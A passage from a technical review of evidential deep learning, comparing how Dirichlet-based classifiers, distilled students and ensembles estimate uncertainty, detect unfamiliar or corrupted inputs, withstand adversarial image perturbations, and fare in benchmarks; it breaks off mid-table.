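Carlotti and colleagues' remedy, density-informed pseudo-counts, replaces the constant 1/λ with $n \hat P(x)$, the size of the training set times the estimated density, so S becomes $K + n \hat P(x)$. With ten classes and an estimated density of 0.01, increasing the training set from 5,000 to 50,000 examples raises S from 60 to 510 and lowers the vacuity from 0.17 to 0.02. They proved that the Dirichlet concentrates on the true class probabilities as n grows, provided that the density estimate and the classifier both converge to the truth. The density model is trained separately from the classifier, so training can't cancel out the factor n as it can in a Posterior Network.

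Even if the uncertainty shrinks as data grow, it may not shrink at the right rate. The evidence still depends on the scale of the features, and the formula makes S grow in proportion to n, while the classifier's actual error may fall at a different rate. The theorem also doesn't compare the width with the reference distribution that Jürgens and colleagues propose.

Shen and colleagues instead attribute the problem to missing uncertainty about which network is right. Training a single network leaves this uncertainty out, so the loss needs an artificial target for the Dirichlet's width. Bootstrap distillation includes it by training a Dirichlet student to copy networks that were trained on different random subsets of the data. In the sample-size test that the label-trained networks failed, the student's mutual information fell steadily towards zero as the training set grew.

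This approach is also closer to the reference distribution, although it uses only one dataset. Each subset held 80% of the training examples, so any two overlapped heavily. In the simpler case of estimating an average, rather than training a network, estimates from such subsets vary only half as much as estimates from fresh datasets of the full size. The student may therefore still be overconfident, even though its uncertainty shrinks as data grow. Shen and colleagues leave a precise analysis of how this uncertainty shrinks in large networks to future work.

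## Behaviour on unfamiliar, corrupted and attacked inputs

The fixed target that keeps S from growing with sample size applies only to familiar inputs, yet many evidential networks still detect unfamiliar ones well. How well depends partly on the kind of input. A far outlier comes from a clearly different source, such as a house number shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. A near outlier belongs to a new class but closely resembles the training data. Under gradual shift, familiar inputs degrade, for example through noise or fog, while their labels stay correct.

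### How evidence grows away from the data

Suppose the training data for two classes form small clusters in a plane, centred on (−2, 0) and (2, 0). A network can separate them using only the horizontal coordinate, a. Let its logits be −10a for class 1 and 10a for class 2, and let ReLU turn them into evidence.

| Input | Evidence | S | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), centre of the class 2 cluster | (0, 20) | 22 | 0.09 |
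| (0, 0), halfway between the clusters | (0, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| (2, 30), far above the class 2 cluster | (0, 20) | 22 | 0.09 |
| (20, 0), far to the right | (0, 200) | 202 | 0.01 |

The network assigns the point far above the cluster as much evidence as the cluster's centre, because its output does not depend on the vertical coordinate. It assigns the point far to the right ten times as much. Vacuity here measures closeness to the class boundary, not distance from the data. The training loss would be the same if the network assigned no evidence outside the clusters.

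Something similar can happen in an image classifier, whose last layer computes each logit from a vector of learned features. The logit is the length of the feature vector times the length of the class's weight vector times the cosine of the angle between them, plus a constant. An image with an unusually long feature vector can therefore get a lot of evidence for a class even if its features match that class only loosely. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* attributes high evidence on unfamiliar images to this. The Sensoy loss encourages this effect because the true class's evidence has no upper limit, and lengthening the feature and weight vectors is an easy way to raise it.

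The paper tested its two remedies separately and together on CIFAR-10. Without either, the network detected house numbers with an AUROC of 33.3%, so it usually gave them more evidence than it gave familiar images. Adding a KL term on the whole Dirichlet raised this to 82.5%. Using the cosine output layer instead, which ignores the length of the feature vector, raised it to 81.5%, and the two together reached 93.6%. The plain network classified only 66.9% of the test images correctly, and each change also improved accuracy, so better features may explain part of the gain. But the KL term alone raised AUROC by 49 points and accuracy by only 7, which suggests that unrestrained evidence was the main problem.

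### Total concentration as an energy score

Shen and colleagues explain why evidential networks often detect outliers anyway by comparing S with the energy of an ordinary classifier:

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed in 2020 to train a classifier to give familiar inputs low energy and outliers high energy. They add a penalty to the cross-entropy for each kind of input:

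$$\text{familiar: } \max(0,\, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2, \qquad \text{outlier: } \max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x))^2$$

The researcher chooses the thresholds $m_{\text{in}}$ and $m_{\text{out}}$. In a Dirichlet network with $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, S is the sum of the exponentiated logits, so the energy is exactly −ln S. Each part of the energy-based loss then has a counterpart in the evidential loss.

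| | Energy-based detector | Evidential network |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of class k | $e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$ | $\alpha_k / S$ |
| Familiarity score | −E(x) | ln S |
| Training on familiar inputs | Pushes the energy below $m_{\text{in}}$ | Pushes S towards K + 1/λ |
| Training on outliers | Pushes the energy above $m_{\text{out}}$ | Pushes S towards K, if the training data include outliers |

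Shen and colleagues match the energy penalty to belief matching by setting $m_{\text{in}} = \ln \lambda$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -\ln K$. With K = 10 classes and λ = 0.0001, the thresholds are −9.2 and −2.3. The match is approximate because the energy penalty stops once an input passes its threshold, while belief matching also pulls S back down when it exceeds the target.

A network trained only on labels has no outlier penalty, but it can still detect unfamiliar inputs because they are unlikely to produce a high S by chance. An S of about 10,000 requires at least one logit of around 9. Training produces such logits by aligning the features of familiar images with their class's weights. If an unfamiliar image's features pointed in a random direction among 512 dimensions, the cosine would typically be only about 0.04, and the feature vector would have to be more than 20 times as long to produce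 the same logit. But real features aren't random. A near outlier shares many features with the familiar classes, and some images have very long feature vectors, so unfamiliar images can still produce a high S.

### Smaller regulariser weights detect better

If S works as a detection score, λ sets how far apart its values for familiar and unfamiliar inputs can be. Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on CIFAR-10 with λ set to 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. They tested each network on house numbers, clothing, Tiny-ImageNet and corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and averaged the four AUROC values. Smaller values of λ always gave better detection.

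With λ = 0.1, the ideal S for a familiar image is 20, only twice the no-evidence value of 10. With λ = 0.0001, it is 10,010, about a thousand times the no-evidence value. The larger gap may leave more room for unfamiliar images to fall in between. Larger values of S alone can't explain the improvement, since AUROC depends only on how the images are ranked.

The best setting for detection trains the network to output 10,000 units of evidence for every clear image, although the training set had only about 4,000 images per class. As with the networks trained without a KL term, vacuity can still rank images usefully, but its value is a poor measure of what the network has learned.

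The preference for a small λ doesn't hold for every evidential network either. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* reached its 93.6% on house numbers with a weight of 0.5, at which the ideal vacuity of a familiar image is about 0.97. That network used the squared error and the cosine output layer, so the two results don't contradict each other. But networks can evidently produce good rankings whether they output almost complete certainty about familiar images or are trained to output almost none.

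### Far outliers can still look familiar

Detection also depends heavily on the training data. Shen and colleagues tested their version of the Sensoy method and belief matching with models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. The table gives AUROC for mutual information, averaged over five runs. The corrupted images were blurred, had their contrast changed or had their pixels shuffled.

| Training data | Method | House numbers (%) | Clothing (%) | Tiny-ImageNet (%) | Corrupted familiar images (%) |
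|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Sensoy method | 96.2 | 90.3 | 86.3 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Belief matching | 97.5 | 93.6 | 87.4 | 98.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Sensoy method | 68.7 | 74.8 | 73.7 | 50.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Belief matching | 71.5 | 74.6 | 71.4 | 64.8 |

On CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet is the hardest to detect, as expected, because it looks most like the training data. This pattern disappears on CIFAR-100, where the Sensoy method detected corrupted images no better than guessing, although it had detected the same types of corruption almost perfectly on CIFAR-10. A classifier with 100 classes has more features that an unfamiliar image might match, and it is less sure of familiar images, so the two are harder to tell apart.

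A more serious failure occurs with medical images. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* trained classifiers on microscope images of eight types of blood cell and tested them on three other medical datasets.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Softmax (AUROC, %) | Sensoy method (%) | The paper's method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 83.8 | 80.4 | 93.6 |
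| CIFAR-10 | Flowers | 80.9 | 82.2 | 87.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 72.7 | 82.6 | 87.6 |
| Blood cells | Colorectal tissue | 45.1 | 31.3 | 72.0 |
| Blood cells | Kidney cells | 55.5 | 43.0 | 76.3 |
| Blood cells | CT scans of organs | 30.4 | 15.3 | 77.5 |

Given a random CT scan of an organ and a random blood cell image, the Sensoy network assigned the scan lower vacuity about 85% of the time, even though the two look nothing alike to a person. An outlier that is obvious to a person can therefore produce strong evidence. The softmax network also scored below 50% on two of the three datasets, so the evidential loss isn't the only cause.

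The paper suggests that medical images produce longer feature vectors because staining and other image acquisition effects overstimulate the network's filters. The support for this is thin. In a comparison of the features of one CIFAR-10 image, one blood cell image and one tissue image, both medical images have unusually large values. But large values for both familiar and unfamiliar images wouldn't explain why the network assigns more evidence to the unfamiliar ones.

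The two studies also report different results for the Sensoy method on house numbers, 96.2% in one and 80.4% in the other. Shen and colleagues used a default λ of 0.0001, while the original recipe raises it to 1. This difference could account for some of the gap, which would fit the results of their λ sweep, but it may not explain all of it because the training recipes differ in other ways too.

### Evidence as a sign of likely errors

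A network can also output low evidence because a familiar input is hard to classify. Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, tested how closely the Sensoy method's uncertainty follows its errors. They trained 90 small image classifiers on MNIST, varying the random seed and the length of the regulariser warm-up. For each digit, they compared the network's uncertainty with its recall, the share of that digit's images it classified correctly.

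The Pearson correlation between recall and uncertainty was −0.9975, so uncertainty rose almost linearly as recall fell. The rank correlation was weaker, at −0.85, which suggests that a few cases with very low recall contribute a lot to the linear fit. The Pearson correlation was much weaker for two methods that also train on outliers, at −0.40 for Prior Networks and −0.49 for a method that generates its own outliers.

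Davies and colleagues then tried to predict the class from the uncertainty value alone. They trained simple classifiers on 80% of the values from a network's test examples and tested them on the rest. For the text datasets, the network was a fine-tuned version of BERT, a pretrained language model.

| Dataset | Number of classes | Accuracy from the uncertainty value alone (%) | Accuracy of the full network (%) |
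|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews, sentiment | 2 | 94.3 | 94.0 |
| Amazon reviews, sentiment | 2 | 92.7 | 92.6 |
| Blog posts, author's gender | 2 | 77.5 | 77.0 |
| Newsgroup posts, topic | 20 | 76.2 | 80.1 |
| MNIST, digit | 10 | 37.9 | 98.1 |

For film reviews, the uncertainty was almost the same for every review with the same predicted sentiment, so it was of little use for telling whether a particular review was unfamiliar. With Prior Networks, the sentiment could be inferred from the uncertainty only 55% of the time, which is close to chance.

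Davies and colleagues trace the effect to the Sensoy method's KL term, which is large when the network misclassifies an example and so removes evidence near class boundaries. This explanation agrees with the two-class calculation for the masked penalty, in which noisier labels raised the ideal vacuity, and it suggests another reason why detection often works. The network may respond to unfamiliar images as it does to images it tends to misclassify, for which it has learned to output less evidence. The results don't rule out that uncertainty contains information beyond the class, because two narrow groups of values can be easy to separate even if outliers fall well outside both.

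### Near outliers among particle jets

If evidence falls for difficult inputs as well as unfamiliar ones, near outliers should be hard to detect, since they resemble the familiar classes that a network already confuses. Khot, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on simulated particle physics data in *Evidential deep learning for uncertainty quantification and out-of-distribution detection in jet identification*. A jet is a spray of particles that starts from a single quark, gluon or heavier particle after a collision. The main dataset had 880,000 jets from light quarks, gluons, top quarks, W bosons and Z bosons. The team left one or more jet types out of training and tested whether vacuity could detect them.

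They kept the original ten-epoch warm-up but multiplied λ by a constant to change its final value. The table gives AUROC for detecting the withheld jets.

| Final λ | Top quarks withheld (%) | W and Z bosons withheld (%) | All three withheld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.0 | 82.4 | 38.6 |
| 0.1 | 70.1 | 70.1 | 71.3 |
| 0.5 | 75.4 | 69.7 | 68.2 |
| 0.6 | 75.6 | 69.0 | 71.4 |
| 1.0 | 74.3 | 66.6 | 69.0 |

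Without the KL term, the ranking was worse than guessing in two of the three experiments, as it was for the unregularised CIFAR-10 network on house numbers. Yet omitting the term gave the best ranking for W and Z bosons. Khot and colleagues still prefer a λ of 0.1 for these bosons, because without the term all the vacuities are close to zero and vary erratically. Someone searching for an unknown type of particle would have no examples of it to use in choosing λ, and a choice based on W and Z bosons would have failed badly on top quarks. They couldn't have detected this failure from accuracy on the familiar jets, which hardly changed with λ.

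Even with the KL term, detection stayed between about 67% and 76%. Khot and colleagues found that this was because the withheld jets and many of the familiar jets both had high vacuity. Quark and gluon jets look very similar, and many of them received high vacuity even when the network classified them correctly. Delaying the KL term until after 30 epochs, to reduce the penalty on such jets, did not improve on the best ordinary schedule in any of the three experiments. Khot and colleagues concluded that ensembles were simpler and more accurate outlier detectors in this study.

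Vacuity was better at finding mistakes. When the network had trained on all five types of jet, vacuity separated misclassified jets from correctly classified ones with an AUROC of 82.2% at λ = 1, compared with 55.0% at λ = 0. On a larger dataset with ten types, the AUROCs were 84.7% and 60.2%. Accuracy fell by one to two points.

The overlap between difficult and unfamiliar inputs is partly by design, since Pandey and colleagues want both to have zero evidence. Combining them is reasonable for a system that only has to decide whether to answer. It is a serious drawback in a search for new particles, because the most uncertain jets would include many ordinary quark and gluon jets.

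### Noise, rain and fog

When inputs shift gradually from the training data, it is less clear how uncertain the model should be. A slightly noisy photograph of a frog still shows a frog, so a low detection rate isn't necessarily a failure. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* added increasingly strong random noise to CIFAR-10 images and measured how well uncertainty separated the noisy images from the clean ones.

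| Standard deviation of the noise | Softmax (AUROC, %) | Sensoy method (%) | The paper's method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51.2 | 53.2 | 62.2 |
| 0.10 | 53.7 | 61.2 | 81.5 |
| 0.20 | 55.9 | 68.8 | 98.6 |

The Sensoy method's uncertainty rose with the noise, but even at the strongest level it was lower for the noisy image than for the clean one in almost a third of random pairs. The same network had scored 80.4% at separating house numbers from clean images. Ideally, uncertainty would increase when the network starts to make more mistakes, but the table doesn't show how much the noise reduced accuracy, so it's unclear whether the rise was large enough.

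The paper also tested driving scenes, adding artificial rain to 500 images and artificial fog to another 500. It reports that its network's average vacuity rose by 0.14, although its listed averages differ by 0.17. Average vacuity rose by 0.03 and 0.06 for two other recent evidential methods. The paper suggests alerting a human driver when vacuity exceeds a threshold. To judge how well that would work, readers would need to know how many foggy scenes would trigger an alert and how many clear scenes would trigger one by mistake, which the averages don't show. The average for ordinary clear scenes was already 0.41.

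### Adversarial attacks

Noise and fog change an image independently of the network, whereas an adversarial attack searches for the small change that most harms the network's output. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) attacked four types of Dirichlet network: the Sensoy method, a reverse-KL Prior Network, a Posterior Network and a student trained by ensemble distribution distillation.

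Their main attack, projected gradient descent, changes the input in repeated small steps that raise the cross-entropy of the correct label. The changed input must stay within a chosen radius of the original, measured as straight-line distance. A change of 0.5 is barely visible in a CIFAR-10 image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over all 3,072 values, each moves by less than 0.01.

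Kopetzki and colleagues first tested whether high certainty still indicated a correct prediction. They scored certainty by differential entropy and measured the area under the precision–recall curve.

| Network on CIFAR-10 | No attack (%) | Radius 0.1 (%) | Radius 0.2 (%) | Radius 0.5 (%) | Radius 1.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensoy method | 97.9 | 85.9 | 57.2 | 10.2 | 4.0 |
| Prior Network | 92.9 | 77.7 | 60.5 | 37.6 | 24.9 |
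| Posterior Network | 98.7 | 88.6 | 56.2 | 7.8 | 1.2 |
| Distilled student | 97.6 | 91.8 | 78.3 | 18.1 | 0.8 |

On Sensorless Drive, where the inputs are measurements instead of images, a radius of 0.1 was enough to reduce all four networks from over 99% to between 8% and 23%.

The ranking itself deteriorated less than these numbers suggest. The precision–recall score depends on how common the positive cases are, and the values here make sense only if the positive cases are correct predictions. A successful attack leaves few correct predictions, so the score would fall even if uncertainty separated correct from incorrect predictions as well as before. The practical conclusion still holds, because most of the confident predictions are wrong after a strong attack. The Prior Network was the most robust at larger radii. Its predicted classes were also slightly harder to change. Kopetzki and colleagues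 suggest this may be because training on outliers acts as a kind of robust training.

They also tested whether uncertainty could distinguish attacked inputs from the originals. None of the networks detected enough attacks to make up for the loss of accuracy, and larger changes were still hard to detect. In one example, small changes turned an image of a frog into a "deer" or a "bird" while S stayed about the same or rose.

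The attack maximises a loss that is higher for confident mistakes, although it does not target uncertainty. Suppose a network with three classes outputs Dirichlet parameters (50, 1, 1) for an image of the first class. Removing all the evidence would raise the cross-entropy of the mean prediction from 0.04 to 1.10. Moving the evidence to the second class (1, 50, 1) would raise it to 3.95 without changing S, and increasing that evidence to give (1, 500, 1) would raise it to 6.22. An attack that follows the gradient therefore tends to create strong evidence for a wrong class. A weaker, one-step attack produced less convincing inputs, which the Posterior Network and the distilled student detected more often. The Posterior Network also did better at detecting large changes to tabular data, where its density model works best.

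Kopetzki and colleagues then designed attacks on the uncertainty score itself, which make an unfamiliar input look familiar or a familiar one look unfamiliar. They found that Dirichlet networks with standard training don't reliably separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs under such attacks. Since S is a sum, an attacker who wants to disguise an unfamiliar image needs to raise the evidence for only one class, and it doesn't matter which.

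## Comparing evidential networks with ensembles fairly

An ensemble takes several times as much compute as a single evidential network, so the result of a comparison depends on what the researchers hold equal. Sensoy and colleagues popularised the evidential approach in 2018 with experiments in which an evidential network was much more uncertain about unfamiliar images than an ensemble was. Ensembles have mostly done better in larger studies since then.

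### The 2018 experiments

Sensoy and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary softmax network, dropout, a deep ensemble and several Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution over their weights. Every method used LeNet, a small convolutional network. The MNIST version had 20 and 50 filters in its two convolutional layers and 500 hidden units. The CIFAR-10 version had 192 filters in each convolutional layer and 1,000 hidden units.

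The unfamiliar inputs for the MNIST networks were images of letters. For CIFAR-10, the team trained on dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks, and used the other five classes as unfamiliar images. Test accuracy on the familiar classes was as follows:

| Method | MNIST (%) | Five CIFAR-10 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax network | 99.4 | 76 |
| Dropout | 99.5 | 84 |
| Deep ensemble | 99.3 | 79 |
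| Two simpler Bayesian networks | 99.1 | 77–78 |
| Bayesian network with a more flexible weight distribution | 99.3 | 84 |
| Sensoy method | 99.3 | 83 |

The Sensoy method was about as accurate as the best competing methods, even though the team counted every prediction with zero evidence as an error. The ensemble was surprisingly inaccurate, scoring five points below dropout on CIFAR-10. The paper doesn't report the number of networks in the ensemble or the number of training runs per result, so readers can't tell how strong a baseline it was.

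The team measured uncertainty by the entropy of the mean prediction for every method, including their own, and plotted how many unfamiliar images fell below each entropy level. The Sensoy network's predictions were much closer to the maximum entropy than any other method's, on both the letters and the withheld CIFAR-10 classes.

These plots contain only unfamiliar images, so a network that gave a uniform prediction for every image, familiar or not, would look perfect. The added 1 in the Dirichlet parameters also raises entropy everywhere. Suppose a ten-class network outputs a logit of 10 for one class and 0 for the others. Softmax gives a prediction with an entropy below 0.01 nats, while ReLU evidence plus 1 gives 1.68 nats. A familiar digit with the same logits would get the same high entropy. AUROC would have avoided this problem because it compares familiar with unfamiliar images.

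A separate plot shows that the Sensoy network's accuracy rose to 100% as it abstained on more of the uncertain images, so it wasn't uncertain about everything. But the plot doesn't include the other methods. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the Sensoy network was less overconfident than the other methods on unfamiliar images, but weaker evidence that it was better at detecting them.

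The team also attacked the networks with a one-step adversarial method. On MNIST, dropout kept the highest accuracy but made its wrong predictions with high confidence, while the Sensoy network gave its wrong predictions very high uncertainty. The team left the ensemble out of this test because its training recipe already includes adversarial examples. That was a reasonable reason to exclude that ensemble, but they could have trained another one without adversarial examples. Because they didn't, the results don't show whether evidential networks are more robust to attack than ensembles.

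### Fifty networks against one

Compute is the most obvious thing to hold equal, and a study from April 2026 shows how large the difference can be. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki fitted a Dirichlet to the predictions of up to 50 ordinary classifiers for each image. For class k, let $\mu_k$ be the average of the classifiers' probabilities and $\sigma_k^2$ their variance. Rearranging the formula for the variance of a Dirichlet gives an estimate of the total concentration:

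$$S_k = \frac{\mu_k (1 - \mu_k)}{\sigma_k^2} - 1$$

They average these estimates over the classes to get S, and set $\alpha_k = \mu_k S$. For three networks that output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the class estimates are 23, 57.7 and 33.7, so S is about 38. Maximum likelihood gave 57 for the same predictions. Most of the gap comes from dividing by M − 1 instead of M in the variance formula, which hardly matters with 50 networks.

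They compared these Dirichlets with two evidential networks on DermaMNIST, a set of about 10,000 skin lesion images in seven classes. All the models used the same pretrained ResNet-18 architecture. Each system abstained when the total variance of its Dirichlet exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold on separate data, aiming for a 10% error rate among the remaining answers. The test set had 1,002 images.

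| Model | Total training epochs | Passes per image | Accuracy on all images (%) | Correct answers after abstaining | Wrong answers after abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, expected cross-entropy | 30 | 1 | 76.05 | 579 | 55 |
| Evidential, squared error and exponential activation | 30 | 1 | 75.15 | 511 | 48 |
| Dirichlets from 50 ordinary networks | 1,000 | 50 | 79.74 | 630 | 71 |

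The 50 networks answered 70% of the images, compared with 63% and 56% for the evidential networks. But they needed 33 times as much training and 50 times as many passes. Their error rate on the images they answered was also higher, at 10.1% compared with just under 9% for the evidential networks.

It is also unclear how much of the 50 networks' advantage comes from better uncertainty estimates. Before abstaining, they made 203 errors, while the evidential networks made 240 and 249. Of the images on which the 50 networks abstained, 44% would have been errors, compared with 50% and 45% for the evidential networks. By this measure, the evidential networks' abstentions were at least as well targeted, though this is easier with more errors to find. Higher accuracy may therefore explain much of the 50 networks' advantage.

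Comparing one evidential network with an ensemble of fifty makes sense for someone who wants the best result regardless of compute. If a system can run only one pass per image, the evidential network should be compared with an ordinary network or a distilled student, which are the realistic alternatives. The ensemble then shows how much better a system with more compute could be.

### Evidential networks and distilled students

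Shen and colleagues made this kind of comparison between six evidential methods that don't learn from a teacher and three kinds of Dirichlet student. All nine need one pass per image. The students copied the predictions of 100 separately trained networks, 100 networks trained on random subsets of the data (bootstrap distillation), or 100 random dropout samples from one network.

The team used VGG-16 and ResNet-18 encoders, the original code where available, and each method's recommended settings. They averaged results over five runs. The table covers seven of the nine methods. Detection is the AUROC of mutual information, averaged over house numbers, clothing, Tiny-ImageNet and corrupted images. Error finding is the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from correct ones using the largest class probability. Fisher-EDL is a variant of the Sensoy method that uses Fisher information in its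 loss.

| Method | Networks trained | CIFAR-10 detection (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 error finding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief matching | 1 | 94.3 | 54.3 | 82.6 |
| Sensoy method | 1 | 92.9 | 62.9 | 84.9 |
| Posterior Network | 1 | 91.8 | 58.0 | 82.6 |
| Fisher-EDL | 1 | 89.9 | 55.9 | 86.1 |
| Dropout student | 2 | 87.8 | 61.0 | 84.4 |
| Ensemble student | 101 | 93.3 | 65.0 | 85.3 |
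| Bootstrap student | 101 | 94.9 | 65.4 | 85.7 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that distillation has a clear advantage. The CIFAR-10 results don't clearly show this, since belief matching detected unfamiliar images better than the ensemble student and almost as well as the bootstrap student, with about a hundredth of the training. The advantage does appear on CIFAR-100, where the ensemble student's average detection score was 75.7%, compared with 70.6% for belief matching and 66.9% for the Sensoy method. The dropout student took little compute to train but scored only 59%, so distilling from a weak source of disagreement didn't help.

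Increasing the number of bootstrap networks from 5 to 100 improved detection, particularly on CIFAR-100. Much of the benefit may therefore depend on using more networks than most people would be willing to train.

The comparison includes neither a full ensemble nor an ordinary softmax network. We can't tell from it how much performance the student networks lost in distillation, or whether the evidential networks improved on an ordinary classifier that uses the same amount of compute. The missing ordinary classifier matters because the team's own theory is that an evidential network's S is a kind of energy score, which can be computed from any softmax network without special training.

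### Differences in accuracy

A method can have a better uncertainty score and still be less useful. Fisher-EDL was the best method at detecting its own errors on CIFAR-100, but it also made more errors than most. Even if it ranked every correct prediction above every wrong one, it could classify only 559 of 1,000 images without a mistake, compared with 654 for the bootstrap student.

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh found the same pattern on ImageNet. They reimplemented 19 methods, 18 of which they could run on that dataset. They trained each method from a pretrained ResNet-50 for 50 epochs, tuned its settings and stopping point, and repeated the best configuration with five seeds. The experiments took 1.5 GPU-years. The table shows how selected methods ranked among the 18.

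| Task | Deep ensemble | Sensoy method | Posterior Network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating correct from wrong predictions | 3rd | 1st | 2nd | 10th |
| Matching disagreement among human annotators | 3rd | 1st | 2nd | 12th |
| Abstaining | 1st | 11th | 13th | 6th |
| Detecting corrupted images | 3rd | 11th | 13th | 15th |

The evidential networks came first and second at separating correct from wrong predictions, ahead of the ensemble. Mucsányi and colleagues also compared each method's uncertainty with how much annotators disagreed about the label. The evidential networks came first here too, but by a small margin, as almost all the methods had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46.

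In the abstention test, the evidential networks fell behind even the ordinary network. The test measures the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of images that the system answers. If a network with accuracy a ranks its predictions perfectly, the area is

$$a\,(1 - \ln a)$$

The limit is 0.975 for the ordinary network, which has an accuracy of 78.5%, and would be 0.966 for a network with an accuracy of 75%. Most of the 18 methods were within 0.03 of each other, so a few points of accuracy can cancel out a better ranking. Mucsányi and colleagues attribute the evidential networks' loss of their advantage to lower accuracy.

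Testing whether an uncertainty score separates correct from wrong predictions measures how well the score identifies a particular network's errors, while the abstention test measures how well the predictions and the score work together. A paper that reports only the first test can make a less accurate network look like an improvement.

### Differences in tuning

The November 2026 benchmark by Hofman and colleagues also used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but generally took each method's settings from the paper that introduced it. The ensemble had ten members, and each result is the average of three runs.

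The Sensoy method and the Posterior Network did consistently worse than a single ordinary network at abstaining. Only some of the methods that need more computation beat the ordinary network at this task. The Sensoy method and the Posterior Network were also among the worst at detecting far outliers, which were photographs of textures and of plants and animals. The ensemble clearly outperformed the ordinary network on these outliers.

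In both benchmarks, evidential networks abstain less effectively than an ordinary network on ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues tuned every method, so a lack of tuning can't be the whole explanation. The results for unfamiliar images conflict, because the tuned evidential networks ranked slightly above the ordinary network at detecting corrupted images. Tuning or the choice of test images could explain this difference.

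Using the original settings particularly handicaps the Sensoy method, because the 2018 paper tested small networks on at most ten classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and the method adds 1 to the evidence for each, so a network needs 8,990 units of evidence for one class to give it a probability of 0.9. A benchmark with original settings shows how a method performs as published, but is less informative about what the method can achieve.

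Choosing a version of evidential learning is also a form of tuning. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki trained six versions with ten seeds each. On CIFAR-100, the share of wrong predictions with confidence above 0.8 ranged from 5.3% for one squared-error version to 18.2% for the exponential version, but on DermaMNIST the exponential version had the lowest share. A benchmark that includes only one version can therefore make the whole family look better or worse than it is.

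Tuning also uses compute that papers rarely count. Trying four values of λ takes four training runs, almost as many as an ensemble of five needs. Only one of those four networks is kept, while the ensemble uses all five of its members.

Hofman and colleagues also separated accuracy from uncertainty in an active learning experiment, where a system repeatedly chooses which unlabelled examples people should label next. On CIFAR-10, ensembles that chose images by uncertainty clearly beat an ordinary network that chose images whose two most likely classes had similar probabilities. But ensembles that chose images at random matched that network, so most of the ensembles' advantage came from being better classifiers. Similar controls would help in other tests, such as comparing an evidential network with an ordinary network of equal accuracy.

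### Outlier data, random seeds and uncertainty scores

Some methods train on outlier images, which give them information that an ordinary ensemble doesn't have, so a fair comparison would give the ensemble the same images. The extra data doesn't always help. Prior Networks were at a disadvantage in the 2019 distillation experiments because the choice of outliers was unsuitable, and in the comparison by Shen and colleagues because of batch normalisation.

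Outlier test sets can also influence a method before the final test. Shen and colleagues used λ = 0.0001 as their default, which was the best of the four values in their experiment on the same four kinds of unfamiliar image. They don't say they chose it for this reason, but the published score may be better than the method would achieve on outliers not used to compare settings.

In a clearer case, documented by Mucsányi and colleagues, the best detector of corrupted images in their benchmark was the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training data. It had been trained to recognise corruption at strength two, the same strength used in the test, and its advantage disappeared at strength three.

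A single training run can also be misleading. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki trained 50 ordinary classifiers on a medical dataset, changing only the random seed. At an error rate of 10%, the share of images each could classify ranged from 56.4% to 69.3%. This 13-point range is almost twice the 7-point gap between the 50-network system and the better evidential network on DermaMNIST. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, belief matching trained on CIFAR-100 detected house numbers with an AUROC of 71.5%, but the standard deviation across five runs was 9.6 points. The ensemble student's 78.1% is therefore not a reliable improvement when that dataset is considered alone.

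The choice of uncertainty score also affects the comparison. Switching from mutual information to differential entropy raises the ensemble student's average detection score on CIFAR-100 from 75.7% to 80.9%. The same switch greatly improved the Natural Posterior Network's poor results on CIFAR-10, so a comparison using only mutual information would seriously understate what that network had learned.

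Mucsányi and colleagues dealt with this by trying up to 14 scores for each method that outputs a distribution and reporting the best. This prevents a poor default score from making a good method look bad. But it favours methods with many possible scores over those with only one, and in practice a user would have to choose a score before seeing the outliers. They also found that scores meant to measure disagreement were often not the best for detecting corrupted images.

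One reason may be that the epistemic and aleatoric scores carry much of the same information. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between them was at least 0.78 for all 12 methods that output a distribution, including the ensemble and both evidential networks. Mucsányi and colleagues argue that some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the dataset, but they estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. Comparing an evidential network's epistemic score with an ensemble's disagreement therefore may not test epistemic uncertainty alone.

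### Ensembles of evidential networks

Researchers don't have to choose between evidential networks and ensembles, because they can train several evidential networks and average them. The uncertainty of such an ensemble has three parts. If $\hat p^{(m)}$ is the mean prediction of member m and $\bar p$ is the average over all M members, then

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathbb{E}_m[H(p)] + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m I_m + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}\big(\hat p^{(m)} \,\|\, \bar p\big)$$

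The term with $\mathbb{E}_m[H(p)]$ is the aleatoric part. $I_m$ is the mutual information within one member's Dirichlet, which a single evidential network also provides. The KL term is the disagreement between members, which an ordinary ensemble also provides. Two small examples with three classes, in nats, show what each part can detect:

| | Dir(28, 1, 1) and Dir(1, 28, 1) | Dir(1, 1, 1) twice |
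|---|---|---|
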